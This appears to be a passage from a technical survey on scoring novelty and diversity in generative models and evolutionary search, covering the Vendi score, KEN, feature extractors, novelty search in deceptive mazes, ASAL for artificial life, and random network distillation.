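The eigenvalues are never negative and add up to 1, so they can be treated like the shares of species in a population. The score is 1 if all the images are identical and $n$ if they are all completely different.

If four images form two pairs of near-duplicates, with similarity $s$ within each pair and 0 between pairs, two of the eigenvalues are $(1+s)/4$ and the other two are $(1-s)/4$.

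| Similarity within pairs | Eigenvalues (two of each) | Vendi score | Average dissimilarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.500, 0 | 2.00 | 0.500 |
| 0.9 | 0.475, 0.025 | 2.44 | 0.525 |
| 0.5 | 0.375, 0.125 | 3.51 | 0.625 |
| 0 | 0.250, 0.250 | 4.00 | 0.750 |

With a similarity of 0.9, the score is close to two, the number of different images a person would count. If the feature extractor reacts to trivial edits and the similarity falls to 0.5, the score for the same four images rises to 3.51. Friedman and Dieng warn that an over-sensitive similarity function makes every set look diverse, and that random noise can also score highly.

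The last column averages the dissimilarity over all entries in the matrix, including each image's comparison with itself. This average can be high even when a set contains many duplicates. In a test on generated molecules, it ranked one model among the most diverse, although the model produced clusters of identical molecules. The Vendi score ranked the same model last.

*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026) notes that the time needed to calculate the score generally grows with the cube of the number of images. Friedman and Dieng give a faster exact method for when the embeddings have fewer dimensions than there are images.

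A high Vendi score can also come from differences between categories. Stein and colleagues compared two versions of an ImageNet generator, one of which was set to favour typical examples of each category. That version's images were visibly less varied within each category, and its per-category Vendi score was lower with every feature extractor, but its overall score was higher with almost all of them. Varied prompts can inflate a text-to-image model's overall score in the same way, which is a reason to use a prompt-aware version such as the *Conditional Vendi Score* (2024).

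The Vendi score has no reference set, so a generator that reproduced four unrelated training images could score 4 out of 4. Zhang, Li and Farnia (2024), in *An Interpretable Evaluation of Entropy-based Novelty of Generative Models*, proposed kernel-based entropic novelty (KEN), which does compare a set with a reference. It looks for types of image that a generator produces more often than they occur in the reference set. A kernel function measures the similarity between images, and the method subtracts the reference set's kernel covariance matrix $C_R$ from the generated set's matrix $C_X$:

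$$\Lambda = C_X - \eta\, C_R, \qquad \text{KEN} = \sum_{i:\,\lambda_i > 0} \lambda_i \ln\frac{S}{\lambda_i}$$

The $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $\Lambda$, and $S$ is the sum of the positive ones. If the types are tightly clustered and well separated, each positive eigenvalue is roughly a type's share of the generated images minus $\eta$ times its share of the reference images.

Suppose half the reference images show lighthouses and half show ships, while a generator produces 40% lighthouses, 30% ships, 20% submarines and 10% whales. With $\eta = 1$, only submarines and whales have positive eigenvalues, 0.2 and 0.1, which sum to $S = 0.3$ and give a KEN score of about 0.19. If the generator replaced the whales with more submarines, the score would fall to 0, because the formula multiplies the amount of novel output by its entropy, and a single type has zero entropy. In practice, images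 of submarines vary, so the score would be slightly above 0, but it would still be low for a completely new type of image.

The parameter $\eta$ sets how strict the score is. With $\eta = 1$, a familiar type counts toward the score if it is more common in the generator's output than in the reference set. If $\eta$ is very large, only types absent from the reference set count.

### How the feature extractor changes the ranking

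Stein and colleagues tested how feature extractors affect comparisons between generators. More than 1,000 paid participants made about 207,000 judgments of whether an image was real or generated. The researchers compared the participants' error rates with 17 metrics for the same 41 generators.

The best-known metric was Fréchet Inception distance (FID), which measures how far the distribution of generated images is from that of real ones. It uses features from Inception-V3, a network trained to sort photographs into a thousand categories. In one study, participants judged diffusion models' images the most realistic on three of four datasets and about as realistic as those from the other leading types of model on the fourth, but FID often ranked generative adversarial networks (GANs) above diffusion models. When the researchers replaced Inception's features with those from another network,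 DINOv2, the ranking agreed much better with the participants' judgments.

FID scores generated images on their similarity to real ones, so it doesn't measure novelty, but a novelty score that uses the same Inception features misses the same differences between images. In pictures of faces, the regions that most affected those features were usually outside the face, so the measured distance between two very different people in similar hats could be small.

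DINOv2 doesn't always agree with people better than Inception does. In one comparison in *Anomaly Score* (2023), FID's correlation with human error rates was −0.71 using Inception and −0.54 using DINOv2. A more negative correlation is better because a low FID should go with images that fool people. The paper still uses DINOv2 for its main comparison because Inception performs poorly on ImageNet generators.

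With more recent generators, the choice of feature extractor can change which one ranks first. *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026) compared methods of adding environmental conditions to photographs by measuring how far their outputs were from real examples. OpenAI's model was closest with CLIP (46.5, against 53.7 for Qwen), while Qwen was closest with DINOv3 (85.4, against 96.8 for OpenAI). The other four methods ranked in the same order with both.

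The choice of extractor also changes which individual images look rare. When Han and colleagues used VGG16, a network trained to classify objects, many of the rarest faces had colourful face paint. With DINO, the rarest faces were turned at various angles and the most common ones looked straight ahead. With CLIP, babies' faces were among the most common images. The choice of features affects diversity scores too. When Friedman and Dieng compared images by their pixels, pictures of aquarium fish had one of the highest Vendi scores because their colours and brightness varied. Pictures of cockroaches on white backgrounds had one of the lowest.

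### Creative Adversarial Networks

In a GAN, a generator produces images while a second network, the discriminator, is trained to distinguish them from real ones. A fully successful generator therefore imitates its training data. Elgammal, Liu and colleagues (2017) argued in *CAN* that this limits the generator's creativity, and designed Creative Adversarial Networks to produce images that look like art but fit no established style.

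The discriminator in their system estimates whether an image looks like art and how well it fits each known style. The generator is rewarded when an image passes as art but the style classifier is uncertain about its style. One way to measure this uncertainty is the entropy of the style probabilities, $-\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$. With four styles, an image with probabilities of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% has an entropy of about 0.24 bits, while an image with 25% for every style has the maximum of 2 bits. *Toward A Neuro-inspired Creative Decoder* includes the same kind of entropy among its measures of novelty.

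Without the first signal, the generator could get a high reward for noise that fits no style, which is a simple form of reward hacking. But an image can also be hard to classify because it blends four familiar styles, or because it copies a painting that was already hard to classify. The reference set is effectively a list of style labels, so the reward can't distinguish these cases from a new style.

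People in the study couldn't distinguish the generated images from work by contemporary artists shown at top art fairs. This is good evidence that the images passed as art, but not that their style was new, because a skilful imitation of contemporary art would pass the same test.

### Asking people which images are original

Chhetri, Healey and Baghbanijam (2026), in *Estimating Image Creativity*, asked 11 people to rate 45 images from the internet for novelty and creativity on a seven-point scale. The two ratings correlated at 0.71. Each participant gave both ratings for every image, which may have made the ratings more alike than if separate groups had given them.

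The researchers also tried to predict the novelty ratings automatically. Networks trained on the pixels were right 25% to 65% of the time, compared with 14% by chance. An anomaly detector did no better at separating the ratings, and its average score was lowest for the images that people rated most novel. But it used CIFAR-10 as its sample of normal images, and ten categories of small photographs poorly represent what people see in everyday life. Only a vision-language model, GPT-o3, gave predictions that the researchers considered accurate. Its prompt included the reasons participants had given for their ratings, such as whether an image looked real or artificial. That makes it a promising way to predict this group's ratings, but 11 people and 45 images are too few to show that it would work for others.

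Artists still tend to score highest in studies that compare people with image generators. In *Stable diffusion models reveal a persisting human and AI gap* (2025), artists' images had the highest overall creativity scores. Non-artists' images and generated images based on human ideas came next, with no significant difference between them, and images generated without human ideas came last. The overall score combined originality with liking, vividness, aesthetics and interest, so the ranking for originality alone could differ.

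*Probing and Inducing Combinational Creativity in Vision-Language Models* (2025) asked people to rank the images in sets of three for novelty and for how well they conveyed a theme. Each set had one image by an artist and two generated with different prompting methods. The artists' images ranked highest overall, and one prompting method ranked clearly above the other.

The wording of the question affects what such ratings measure. *Cultural Alien Sampler* (2025) had 50 people choose the more original of two images, considering both whether they had seen or imagined a painting like it before and whether it was interesting or valuable. A strange but dull image could therefore lose to a more familiar one. *How LLMs See Creativity* (2026) told language models to focus on the originality of the idea, not artistic quality, when rating sketches, but simply asked them to rate the creativity of AI-generated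 images. A score of 4 may therefore mean something different for a sketch than for a generated image.

Some researchers replace the raters with a model of human preferences. *A Creative Agent is Worth a 64-Token Template* (2026) treats PickScore and ImageReward, which predict which images people prefer, as suitable for assessing novelty and originality. But people often prefer attractive versions of familiar subjects, so a well-lit photograph of an ordinary lighthouse could easily outscore an image of a lighthouse growing out of a teacup.

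## Simulations: distance between behaviours

A simulated robot runs a program, usually a small neural network that turns sensor readings into movements. Its behaviour is what it does when the program runs. A novelty score could compare programs or behaviours, but researchers usually compare behaviours, because very different programs can produce the same behaviour and a small change to a program can produce a very different one.

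Doncieux, Paolo and colleagues (2020), in *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable*, used a toy problem with both features. A program is a pair of numbers between −5 and 5, and its behaviour is a single number in the same range:

$$b = -5\,\sin\left(\frac{2\pi x_1}{11 - 1.8\,x_2}\right)$$

Every program with $x_1 = 0$ has a behaviour of 0. The programs (0, −5) and (0, 5) therefore behave identically, although their second numbers are as far apart as the problem allows. When $x_2 = 5$, raising $x_1$ from 0 to 0.5 moves the behaviour from 0 to −5, the edge of its range. A score based on the distance between programs would be large for the first pair and small for the second.

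For the novelty score, each run is represented by a behaviour descriptor, a list of numbers that records what happened in the run. For a robot in a maze, *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) used the position where the robot stopped. The robots' networks could grow without limit, but a closed maze has a limited number of places to stop, so there are far fewer possible behaviours than possible networks. The descriptor also depends on the starting point, the length of the run and the maze, so scores are comparable only if these stay the same.

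### Novelty search step by step

Most evolutionary algorithms make random changes to a population of programs and keep those that come closest to a goal. Novelty search, which Lehman and Stanley first described in 2008, keeps the programs whose behaviour differs most from earlier behaviour. Each generation has four steps.

1. The algorithm runs every program and records its descriptor.
2. It finds the $k$ behaviours closest to each descriptor, searching both the current population and an archive of past behaviours. The average distance to them is the novelty score.
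3. The programs with the highest scores become the parents of the next generation.
4. Some of the new behaviours go into the archive. Lehman and Stanley stored those that scored above a threshold, while other versions store the most novel few or a random sample.

In symbols, if $b(x)$ is the descriptor of program $x$ and $b_1, \dots, b_k$ are its nearest neighbours, the score is

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} d(b(x), b_i)$$

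Suppose that $k = 2$ and the archive contains the positions (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). This example omits the current population for simplicity.

| Final position | Distances to the two nearest | Novelty score |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.71, 0.71 | 0.71 |
| (3, 4) | 4.24, 4.47 | 4.36 |
| (300, 400) | 499.2, 499.4 | 499.3 |

The robot at (300, 400) scores more than a hundred times as much as the robot at (3, 4), even though it has only walked in a straight line across empty ground and the other may have found its way round a corner. Lehman and Stanley's own maze metric squares the distances, which would widen the gap to about 249,300 for the robot at (300, 400) against 19 for the one at (3, 4).

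Storing the distant position doesn't immediately stop robots near it from scoring highly. A second robot that stops one step away, at (300, 401), is 1 from the stored position and 500 from the next nearest, so it still scores about 250. If the archive holds both earlier positions, a third robot at (300, 402) scores only 1.5. But a robot sent in a different direction can then get another high score.

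### Deceptive mazes

Lehman and Stanley tested novelty search in mazes with dead ends close to the goal. A robot rewarded for finishing near the goal tends to get stuck in a dead end, because the correct route first leads away from the goal. Lehman and Stanley call such a problem deceptive. The robots had six sensors for the distance to walls and four for the direction of the goal. A robot solved the maze if it stopped within five units of the goal.

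The experiment compared three rewards: the novelty score, closeness to the goal and a random number. Each was used with the same evolutionary algorithm, NEAT, which starts with very small networks and gradually adds connections.

| Maze | Reward | Runs that solved it | Average number of robots tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | Novelty | 40 of 40 | 18,274 |
| Medium | Closeness to goal | 40 of 40 | 56,334 |
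| Medium | Random | 21 of 40 | – |
| Hard | Novelty | 39 of 40 | 35,109 (successful runs) |
| Hard | Closeness to goal | 3 of 40 | – |
| Hard | Random | 4 of 40 | – |

In the hard maze, rewarding closeness to the goal worked no better than choosing parents at random. (The paper later gives four successes instead of three, which doesn't change the comparison.) Novelty search didn't get stuck in dead ends because each robot that stopped in one made that place less novel. Once robots had stopped in the places that were easy to reach, only those that could steer through the rest of the maze scored well, and eventually one reached the goal. Lehman and Stanley also found that novelty search produced two-legged robots that walked significantly further than those evolved for walking. Novelty search initially rewards new ways of falling over, but when those run out, a robot has to stay upright to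 do anything new.

The maze result has held up in later work. Gravina, Liapis and Yannakakis (2017), in *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence*, used four hand-made mazes and 60 generated ones, and novelty search again beat a search that rewarded closeness to the goal. Their method, surprise search, did slightly better than novelty search. It predicts the next generation's behaviour from trends in previous generations and rewards robots for departing from the prediction. In their card-game example, every card so far has been different, so another new card is novel but expected, while a repeat is surprising but not novel. Surprise search can therefore return to places that novelty search would avoid.

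### The opened maze and minimal criteria

Lehman and Stanley then removed two of the hard maze's outer walls so that robots could leave. Novelty search solved this version in only 5 of 100 runs, and rewarding closeness to the goal solved it in 2. The difference was not significant.

They had predicted the failure. In the closed maze, a robot can reach a new place only by getting past obstacles, so a new final position is evidence of better navigation. Outside the maze, a robot can reach a new place just by leaving at a slightly different angle. Doncieux and colleagues note that novelty search tends to spread its robots evenly over the places they can reach. If the robots can roam a square five times as wide as the maze, an even spread would leave only about 4% of them inside it, because the maze takes up 4% of the area. The rest would be false positives, and the search would keep producing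 more of them because it breeds from its highest scorers.

In 2010, Lehman and Stanley proposed minimal criteria novelty search to restrict the search. A program that fails a stated test scores zero, however unusual its behaviour, and the rest compete on novelty as before. In the opened maze, the test could be that the robot stops inside the original walls. The robot at (300, 400) would then score zero, and robots would again have to navigate the maze to reach new positions.

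The criterion can also exclude the intermediate steps that novelty search is meant to preserve. If it required a robot to finish closer to the goal than it started, robots partway along the correct route would fail, because that route first leads away from the goal. Selection would again favour robots that head into dead ends. A requirement that two-legged robots stay upright would reject nearly all the early ones. If no program in the first generation passes, every score is zero and selection is random until one does. A safe criterion rules out only behaviour that is useless both in itself and as a step towards something else, and such behaviour is hard to recognise in an unfamiliar problem.

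A person can also steer the search. Woolley and Stanley (2013), in *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution*, let a user pick promising robots from a screen and request a short novelty search starting from them. In the deceptive mazes, this found solutions with a third to a quarter of the effort of novelty search alone and in about a tenth of the time, even with a person involved. The method requires a user who can recognise a promising step, and that user's taste affects what the search finds.

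### How the descriptor sets the strictness

The novelty score is stricter with a coarse descriptor, which merges behaviours that differ, than with a fine one, which separates behaviours that differ only in detail. Lehman and Stanley tested both extremes in the closed hard maze.

The coarse version laid a grid over the maze and treated all robots that stopped in the same square as identical. The grids ranged from 2 × 2 squares to about 17 million on each side. Only the two coarsest slowed the search noticeably. With the worst, the 4 × 4 grid, the search needed 117,107 robots on average, about three times as many as with the original descriptor. Across all grid sizes, only 4 of 960 runs failed to find a solution within 500,000 robots. Robots in distant parts of the maze still counted as different, which was enough for the search to make progress.

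For the fine version, Lehman and Stanley recorded up to 200 positions along each robot's route. Such a descriptor can make a small difference in behaviour look large. If two robots follow the same route, but one is a single unit to the side at each of the 200 points, the squared distance between them is 200. A robot that matches the first until the last point and then ends up 14 units away gets about the same score. Yet the search was not significantly slower with 200 positions than with one. Lehman and Stanley attribute this to NEAT trying small networks first, since these rarely produce erratic routes. A system that begins with large networks might not have the same protection. A simulation with random disturbances would also lack it, because the same program could take a slightly different route each time and count as new.

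Which behaviours a descriptor merges matters more than how many it merges. When Lehman and Stanley described each robot only by its distance from the goal, novelty search solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs. This descriptor distinguishes far more than 16 behaviours, but it gives the same value to a robot in a dead end 50 units from the goal and a robot 50 units away on the correct route. Once the dead-end behaviour was in the archive, the robot on the correct route no longer counted as novel.

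A descriptor can also be too strict and too loose at once. Doncieux and colleagues give the example of describing a maze robot by the direction it faces at the end. Robots that stop facing north in opposite corners of the maze would count as identical, while a robot could achieve every possible behaviour by spinning on the spot.

These experiments measure how well a descriptor guides a search towards a goal the researchers already knew. A descriptor can do this well without matching anyone's idea of an interesting robot. Final position works in a maze because the task is to reach a location, but it would be useless for comparing styles of walking.

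### Learning the descriptor

When nobody knows which aspects of behaviour matter, a neural network can learn the descriptor. An autoencoder learns to compress its input, such as an image of the simulation, into a few numbers and to rebuild the input from them. Those numbers can then serve as the descriptor.

*Discovering and Exploiting Sparse Rewards in a Learned Behavior Space* (Paolo, Coninx and colleagues, 2021) introduces STAX, a system that trains its autoencoder during the search. STAX periodically retrains the autoencoder on observations collected from the programs it runs, then recalculates the stored descriptors. It also favours behaviours that the autoencoder reconstructs badly, so the network works partly as a learned novelty detector. On three tasks with rare rewards, STAX performed about as well as existing methods while needing much less prior information about the task.

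A learned descriptor still misses some differences between behaviours, but it is harder to predict which ones. An autoencoder trained to reproduce pixels keeps the features that account for most of the image. A ball three pixels wide covers about 0.2% of a 64 × 64 pixel image, so the network can leave it out with almost no increase in reconstruction error, even if moving the ball is the whole task. Retraining also changes the distances between behaviours, so a score of 0.3 from early in the search may not mean the same as a 0.3 from later on.

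Researchers in artificial life, who study lifelike processes in simulations, often have no task. One of their best-known systems is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives if two or three are. Lenia, introduced by Bert Wang-Chak Chan, is a version with continuous space, time and cell values. With some settings, it produces blobs that keep their shape and glide across the grid like microbes. *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (2026), which studies how these blobs respond when part of their surroundings is hidden from them, lists several projects that have used Lenia to test automated discovery.

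Lenia needs automated search because it has so many settings. One version has 45 numbers for the rules and 3,072 for the starting pattern. LeniaBreeder, a search system for Lenia, can use hand-made descriptors, such as a creature's mass and speed, or run in a version that needs none. Reinke and colleagues had earlier searched the space learned by an autoencoder. *Discovering Sensorimotor Agency in Cellular Automata using Diversity Search* (2024) sets a target behaviour, adjusts the rules to get as close to it as possible, and then repeats the process with other targets. *The Artificial Experimentalist* (2026) uses reinforcement learning with self-chosen goals to discover and control self-organising patterns.

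Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models*, argue that an autoencoder trained only on images from one simulation may not learn to represent them as people do, because the images vary too little. They instead used CLIP, which was trained on a wide variety of images, but probably few of cellular automata.

### ASAL and novelty over time

Kumar and colleagues' system, Automated Search for Artificial Life (ASAL), can look for simulations that match a written description, that differ from each other, or that keep producing something new. Only the last search scores a simulation against its own past. If $z_T$ is the CLIP embedding of the frame at time $T$, the score of a simulation with settings $\theta$ is

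$$OE(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_T\left[1 - \max_{T' < T} \cos(z_T, z_{T'})\right]$$

The score is the average distance between each frame and the most similar earlier frame over the run. (The original formula minimises the similarity, which selects the same simulations.) Kumar and colleagues call this an open-endedness score, after a system's ability to keep producing interesting things forever. It compares each frame only with the simulation's own earlier frames, so it doesn't show whether another simulation has already done the same.

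A high average doesn't always mean lasting novelty. Suppose that a single angle describes each frame's embedding, and each run has five frames.

| Simulation | Angles of the frames | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 0°, 0°, 0°, 0°, 0° | 0 |
| Steady change | 0°, 20°, 40°, 60°, 80° | 0.06 |
| Alternation between two pictures | 0°, 80°, 0°, 80°, 0° | 0.21 |

The alternating simulation shows only two pictures but scores more than three times as high as the one that changes steadily, because its single large jump dominates a short average. With 15 frames, the steadily changing simulation scores higher. Recording the steady change twice as often halves the steps to 10° and cuts its score to about a quarter. Scores are therefore comparable only between runs of the same length, sampled at the same rate.

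Kumar and colleagues applied the score to all $2^{18} = 262{,}144$ rules of the same general form as the Game of Life. Each rule specifies, for each of the nine possible numbers of living neighbours, whether a dead cell comes alive and whether a living cell survives. The highest-scoring rules produced patterns that neither settled down nor exploded, and the Game of Life was in the top 5%.

The high score for a rule people have found interesting for decades is encouraging, but one famous rule is a weak test of the ranking. Since 5% of the rules is about 13,000, thousands might rank above it. Having people rate a random sample of rules would be a stronger test. Kumar and colleagues also compared a rule chosen using CLIP with one chosen using pixels, and found that the first moved further through CLIP's embedding space. The search selected the first rule for that movement, so the result isn't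 independent evidence that the rule looks more inventive to a person.

"Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models" didn't search Lenia for open-endedness, because preliminary experiments suggested that Lenia has difficulty sustaining novelty. It searched Lenia for a varied set of simulations instead, and found many new patterns that resemble cells and bacteria under a microscope. Judging by eye, the researchers thought the results seemed slightly less varied with DINOv2 in place of CLIP, and much less varied with pixels. They were comparing variety across simulations, not novelty over time.

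### What CLIP may fail to register

CLIP processes one frame at a time, so it has no direct information about movement. A ring of identical dots turning clockwise can produce the same frames as one turning anticlockwise. In a still image, a creature that begins to hunt may look the same as one that drifts. Kumar and colleagues suggest replacing CLIP with a model that takes video as input, which could detect some of these differences.

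The network may also miss changes that have no familiar visual counterpart. Stein and colleagues found that CLIP-based metrics respond mostly to a few main objects in photographs, and a cellular automaton may not contain anything that CLIP recognises as an object. If a field of flickering cells began to copy a structure or carry out a calculation, CLIP might still register the same speckled texture. This false negative could be serious, since artificial-life researchers are looking for such events.

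The same insensitivity can be useful. In a simulation of random noise, every frame has new pixels, so a pixel-based score would be high throughout. CLIP would probably give all the frames similar embeddings, which is closer to what a person sees.

Changes of little interest can also raise the score. If a Lenia creature dies out, the first blank frame is unlike any earlier frame and raises the score once. Later blank frames add nothing, so the effect matters most in short runs.

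### Successors to ASAL

*Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* (Baid, Erlebach and colleagues, 2025) introduces ASAL++, which adds a second model to ASAL. A person supplies a first description, such as "a caterpillar", and ASAL adjusts Lenia's settings until the simulation resembles it according to CLIP. Gemma-3, a small open model from Google, then receives a video of the result and generates the next target. One version requires the simulation to match only the newest target, while the other requires it to pass through all the targets so far in order.

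The researchers started from nine descriptions and ran eight rounds for each. They measured the results with ASAL's open-endedness score.

| Version | Average score | Change from first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Newest target only | 0.052 | +0.009 ± 0.004 |
| All targets in order | 0.049 | +0.002 ± 0.004 |

The paper concludes that aiming only at the newest target produces more novelty, but the evidence is weak. The difference between the two versions could easily be due to chance, according to a paired comparison calculated from the nine published results. The improvement of 0.009 over plain ASAL is borderline (p is about 0.05), and two of the nine runs got worse.

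The score also misses much of what the first version seems to do well. The first version's simulations changed character from one round to the next, but the score only compares frames within a single simulation. Measuring the change between rounds would require an archive of earlier rounds, as in novelty search.

Both versions had trouble continuing to produce novelty. Patterns sometimes vanished, and in the version with all the targets they sometimes never came back. Starting from "a flower", Gemma-3 proposed "fragment" in each of the last four rounds, even though its instructions listed the earlier targets and asked for something significantly different. A language model that supplies the goals can therefore start repeating them while the simulation could still produce new behaviours.

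Pursuing one target at a time may limit what a search can find. Woolley and Stanley describe Picbreeder, a website where people evolved images by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked from a set of 15. Users produced a picture of a skull in 74 generations without planning to. When researchers made the skull a target for the same evolutionary algorithm, 20 attempts of 30,000 generations each failed to reproduce it.

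*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) repeated Picbreeder with vision-language models in place of the human users. The models choose images as they go, so the search needs no fixed target or distance formula. The paper opens with novel images found this way but labels them as cherry-picked, so they show that such a search can produce striking images but not how often it does.

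## Detectors trained on a system's past outputs

A learned detector is a model trained on a system's past outputs. Its error on a new output, or its classification of that output, serves as the output's novelty score. The detector can replace the archive used in novelty search. Its weights hold what it has learned from past outputs, so the outputs themselves no longer have to be stored.

### Why replace the archive

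Searching an archive takes longer as it grows, so researchers usually limit its size. In *BR-NS*, Salehi, Coninx and Doncieux (2021) warn that too low a limit can make a search lose track of where it has been and keep returning to the same places, which they call cycling. A neural network takes the same time to score an output whether it has learned from a thousand earlier outputs or a million.

Distances also become less informative as the number of dimensions grows. Two random points in a square with sides of length 1 are about 0.5 apart on average, with a standard deviation of 0.25, so some pairs are much closer than others. In a 600-dimensional cube with sides of the same length, the average distance is about 10, but the standard deviation is still only about 0.24. A new point's nearest neighbour among thousands is almost as far away as its furthest neighbour. Real outputs don't fill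 the space this evenly, so the effect is usually weaker. It has mattered little in novelty search, where most behaviour descriptors have fewer than eight numbers, but text and image embeddings often have hundreds of numbers.

### Random network distillation

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, designed a detector for agents that play video games. It has two neural networks. The target network $f$ has random weights that never change, and it turns each game screen into a list of numbers. The predictor network $\hat f$ learns to reproduce those numbers for the screens that the agent has seen. The loss that training reduces is also the novelty score:

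$$N(x) = \|\hat f(x;\theta) - f(x)\|^2$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the predictor's weights. The target's numbers are arbitrary, but they are useful because the predictor can learn them only from examples, so its error tends to be lower on screens like those it has seen.

The researchers first tried the idea on handwritten digits. They trained predictors on mixtures of zeros and one other digit, varying the proportions but not the total number of images, and measured the error on unseen images of the other digit. The error fell as the training set contained more examples of that digit, as expected if the score measures familiarity. But a zero looks very different from most other digits, so this is an easy test, and it doesn't show whether the score would be higher for a seven written in an unusual way.

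In the game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent rewarded only for this score consistently found more than half of the rooms. The score rose sharply when the agent picked up an object or narrowly escaped an enemy, but also when it lost a life.

The size of the score is hard to interpret. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation*, point out that it doesn't correspond to a number of earlier visits, and that how quickly it falls depends on the details of training. In their version, the target gives a different answer each time, drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\mu(x)$ and variance $\sigma^2$. After $n$ visits to $x$, the best prediction is the average of the $n$ answers. Its expected squared distance from the mean is

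$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\bar f_n(x) - \mu(x))^2\right] = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

After ten visits, the score should therefore be a tenth of what it was after one. This is exact only if the predictor averages the answers for each screen separately. A real network uses the same weights for every screen, so visiting one screen also changes the scores of others.

### BR-NS

Salehi and colleagues applied random network distillation to the behaviour of simulated robots. Their method, Behavior Recognition based Novelty Search (BR-NS), gives both networks a behaviour descriptor instead of a game screen. Each generation has five steps.

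1. The algorithm makes new programs by randomly changing those in the current population.
2. It runs each new program, and the difference between the two networks' outputs for its behaviour is the novelty score.
3. It adds the new behaviours, along with the target's outputs for them, to a training set.
4. It keeps the most novel programs from the old and new ones combined.
5. It trains the predictor briefly on the training set, typically for one to five steps, and then empties the set.

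Because of the last step, the predictor never trains on a behaviour from an earlier generation unless a new program repeats it.

### Retrained autoencoders and exemplar classifiers

DeLeNoX, which Antonios Liapis and colleagues introduced in 2013, generates two-dimensional spaceships for arcade games. It alternates between running a novelty search, which looks for varied spaceships that meet a set of constraints, and training an autoencoder on the spaceships found so far. The next search measures how different two spaceships are by comparing the numbers the autoencoder produces for them.

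The novelty score is therefore a distance in a learned space, not the autoencoder's error. Which differences affect the score depends on what the previous searches found. If those spaceships differed mainly in their wings, the autoencoder would probably use most of its numbers to describe wings, and a new kind of cockpit might barely change the score.

A classifier can also act as the detector. Griesbach and D'Eramo (2024), in *Deterministic Exploration via Stationary Bellman Error Maximization*, list telling seen from unseen states among the ways to reward exploration. Exemplar models, proposed by Justin Fu, John Co-Reyes and Sergey Levine in 2017, train a classifier to distinguish one new item from all the past ones. The easier this is, the more novel the item. If the classifier sees the new item as often as it sees past items, the best possible classifier gives the new item the score

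$$D(x) = \frac{1}{1 + p(x)}$$

where $p(x)$ is the share of past items identical to $x$. An item that makes up half of the past scores 0.67, and one that has never occurred scores 1.

A perfect classifier would give a score of 1 to every item that isn't an exact copy of a past one, so it would be as lenient as exact matching. For trivial variations to score lower, the classifier must sometimes mistake them for past items. Researchers can cause such mistakes by adding noise to the items or limiting the network, and the score becomes stricter the more they do either.

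### Surprise search

The detector in surprise search predicts where outputs are heading instead of recognising past ones. Gravina and colleagues group the robots' final positions in each generation into clusters, and match each cluster to one from the generation before. They assume each cluster's centre will move again by the same distance in the same direction. A robot's score is its distance from the nearest predicted centre, or its average distance from the nearest two.

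If a centre moved from (10, 10) to (14, 10), the prediction for the next generation is (18, 10). A robot that stops there scores 0, even if no robot has stopped there before. One that returns to (10, 10) scores 8 if no other prediction is closer.

In the hardest of the four hand-made mazes, surprise search succeeded in 67 of 100 runs and novelty search in 48. A version of surprise search that measured distance from the current centres, without prediction, succeeded in 39. Another version that used random predictions never succeeded, so the predictions seem to help.

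The researchers tuned both methods on the same mazes, but tried about two dozen settings for surprise search and only six for novelty search. The results from the 60 generated mazes are more convincing because the settings were the same for all of them. Surprise search had more successes than novelty search in 40% of these mazes and fewer in 8%.

### Forgetting and cycling

A detector that trains only on recent outputs can forget earlier ones. Suppose two numbers describe each behaviour. The target adds them, so its weights are both 1. The predictor multiplies each number by a weight of its own and adds the results. Behaviour A is (1, 0), B is (1, 1) and C is (0, 1). The system has produced A and B but never C.

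| Predictor's training | Predictor's weights | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| A only | 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A, then B | 1.5, 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A and B together | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After training on A, the predictor gives A a score of 0. Training on B alone then changes both weights, and A's score rises to 0.25. C, which was never used in training, also scores 0.25, so the score doesn't distinguish a forgotten behaviour from a new one.

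Salehi and colleagues propose two measures of cycling. Let $Q(i,j)$ be the average novelty score that generation $j$'s detector gives to the population of generation $i$. The first measure compares a population's later scores with its original score:

$$\eta(i) = \mathbb{E}_{j>i}\left[\frac{Q(i,j)}{Q(i,i)}\right]$$

It should be below 1, because behaviour should become less novel once the system has produced it. The second measure, $\kappa$, takes the population's lowest score and counts the later generations in which that population scores clearly higher.

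Suppose a population's original score is 1.0, and six later generations score it at 0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.8. Then $\eta$ is 0.45, which looks fine. But if a rise has to exceed 0.1 to count, $\kappa$ is 3, because the last three generations score the old behaviour as increasingly new.

Two simulations compared BR-NS with an archive. The first was a maze with dead ends, where the descriptor was the robot's final position. Over 20 runs, both methods eventually reached every part of the maze, although BR-NS was slightly slower. Neither showed cycling. The archive could hold 10,000 positions, which is plenty for a small maze.

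The second simulation put a four-legged "ant" in a larger maze. The descriptor had 32 numbers, giving the ant's position at 16 points along its path. With archives of 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 paths, the scores of old populations first fell and then rose again, in one case to above their original level. All three archives had an $\eta$ below 1 but a high $\kappa$. Both measures were lower for BR-NS. BR-NS took about as long to calculate the scores as the smallest archive and a quarter as long as the largest.

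Each method was run only three times, and every method found a solution within the first hundred generations, so there is no evidence that less cycling helped solve the task. The largest archive seemed to explore slightly more than BR-NS. Both measures also test only whether old behaviour keeps a low score, not whether new behaviour gets a high one, so a detector that eventually scored everything close to zero would do very well on both.

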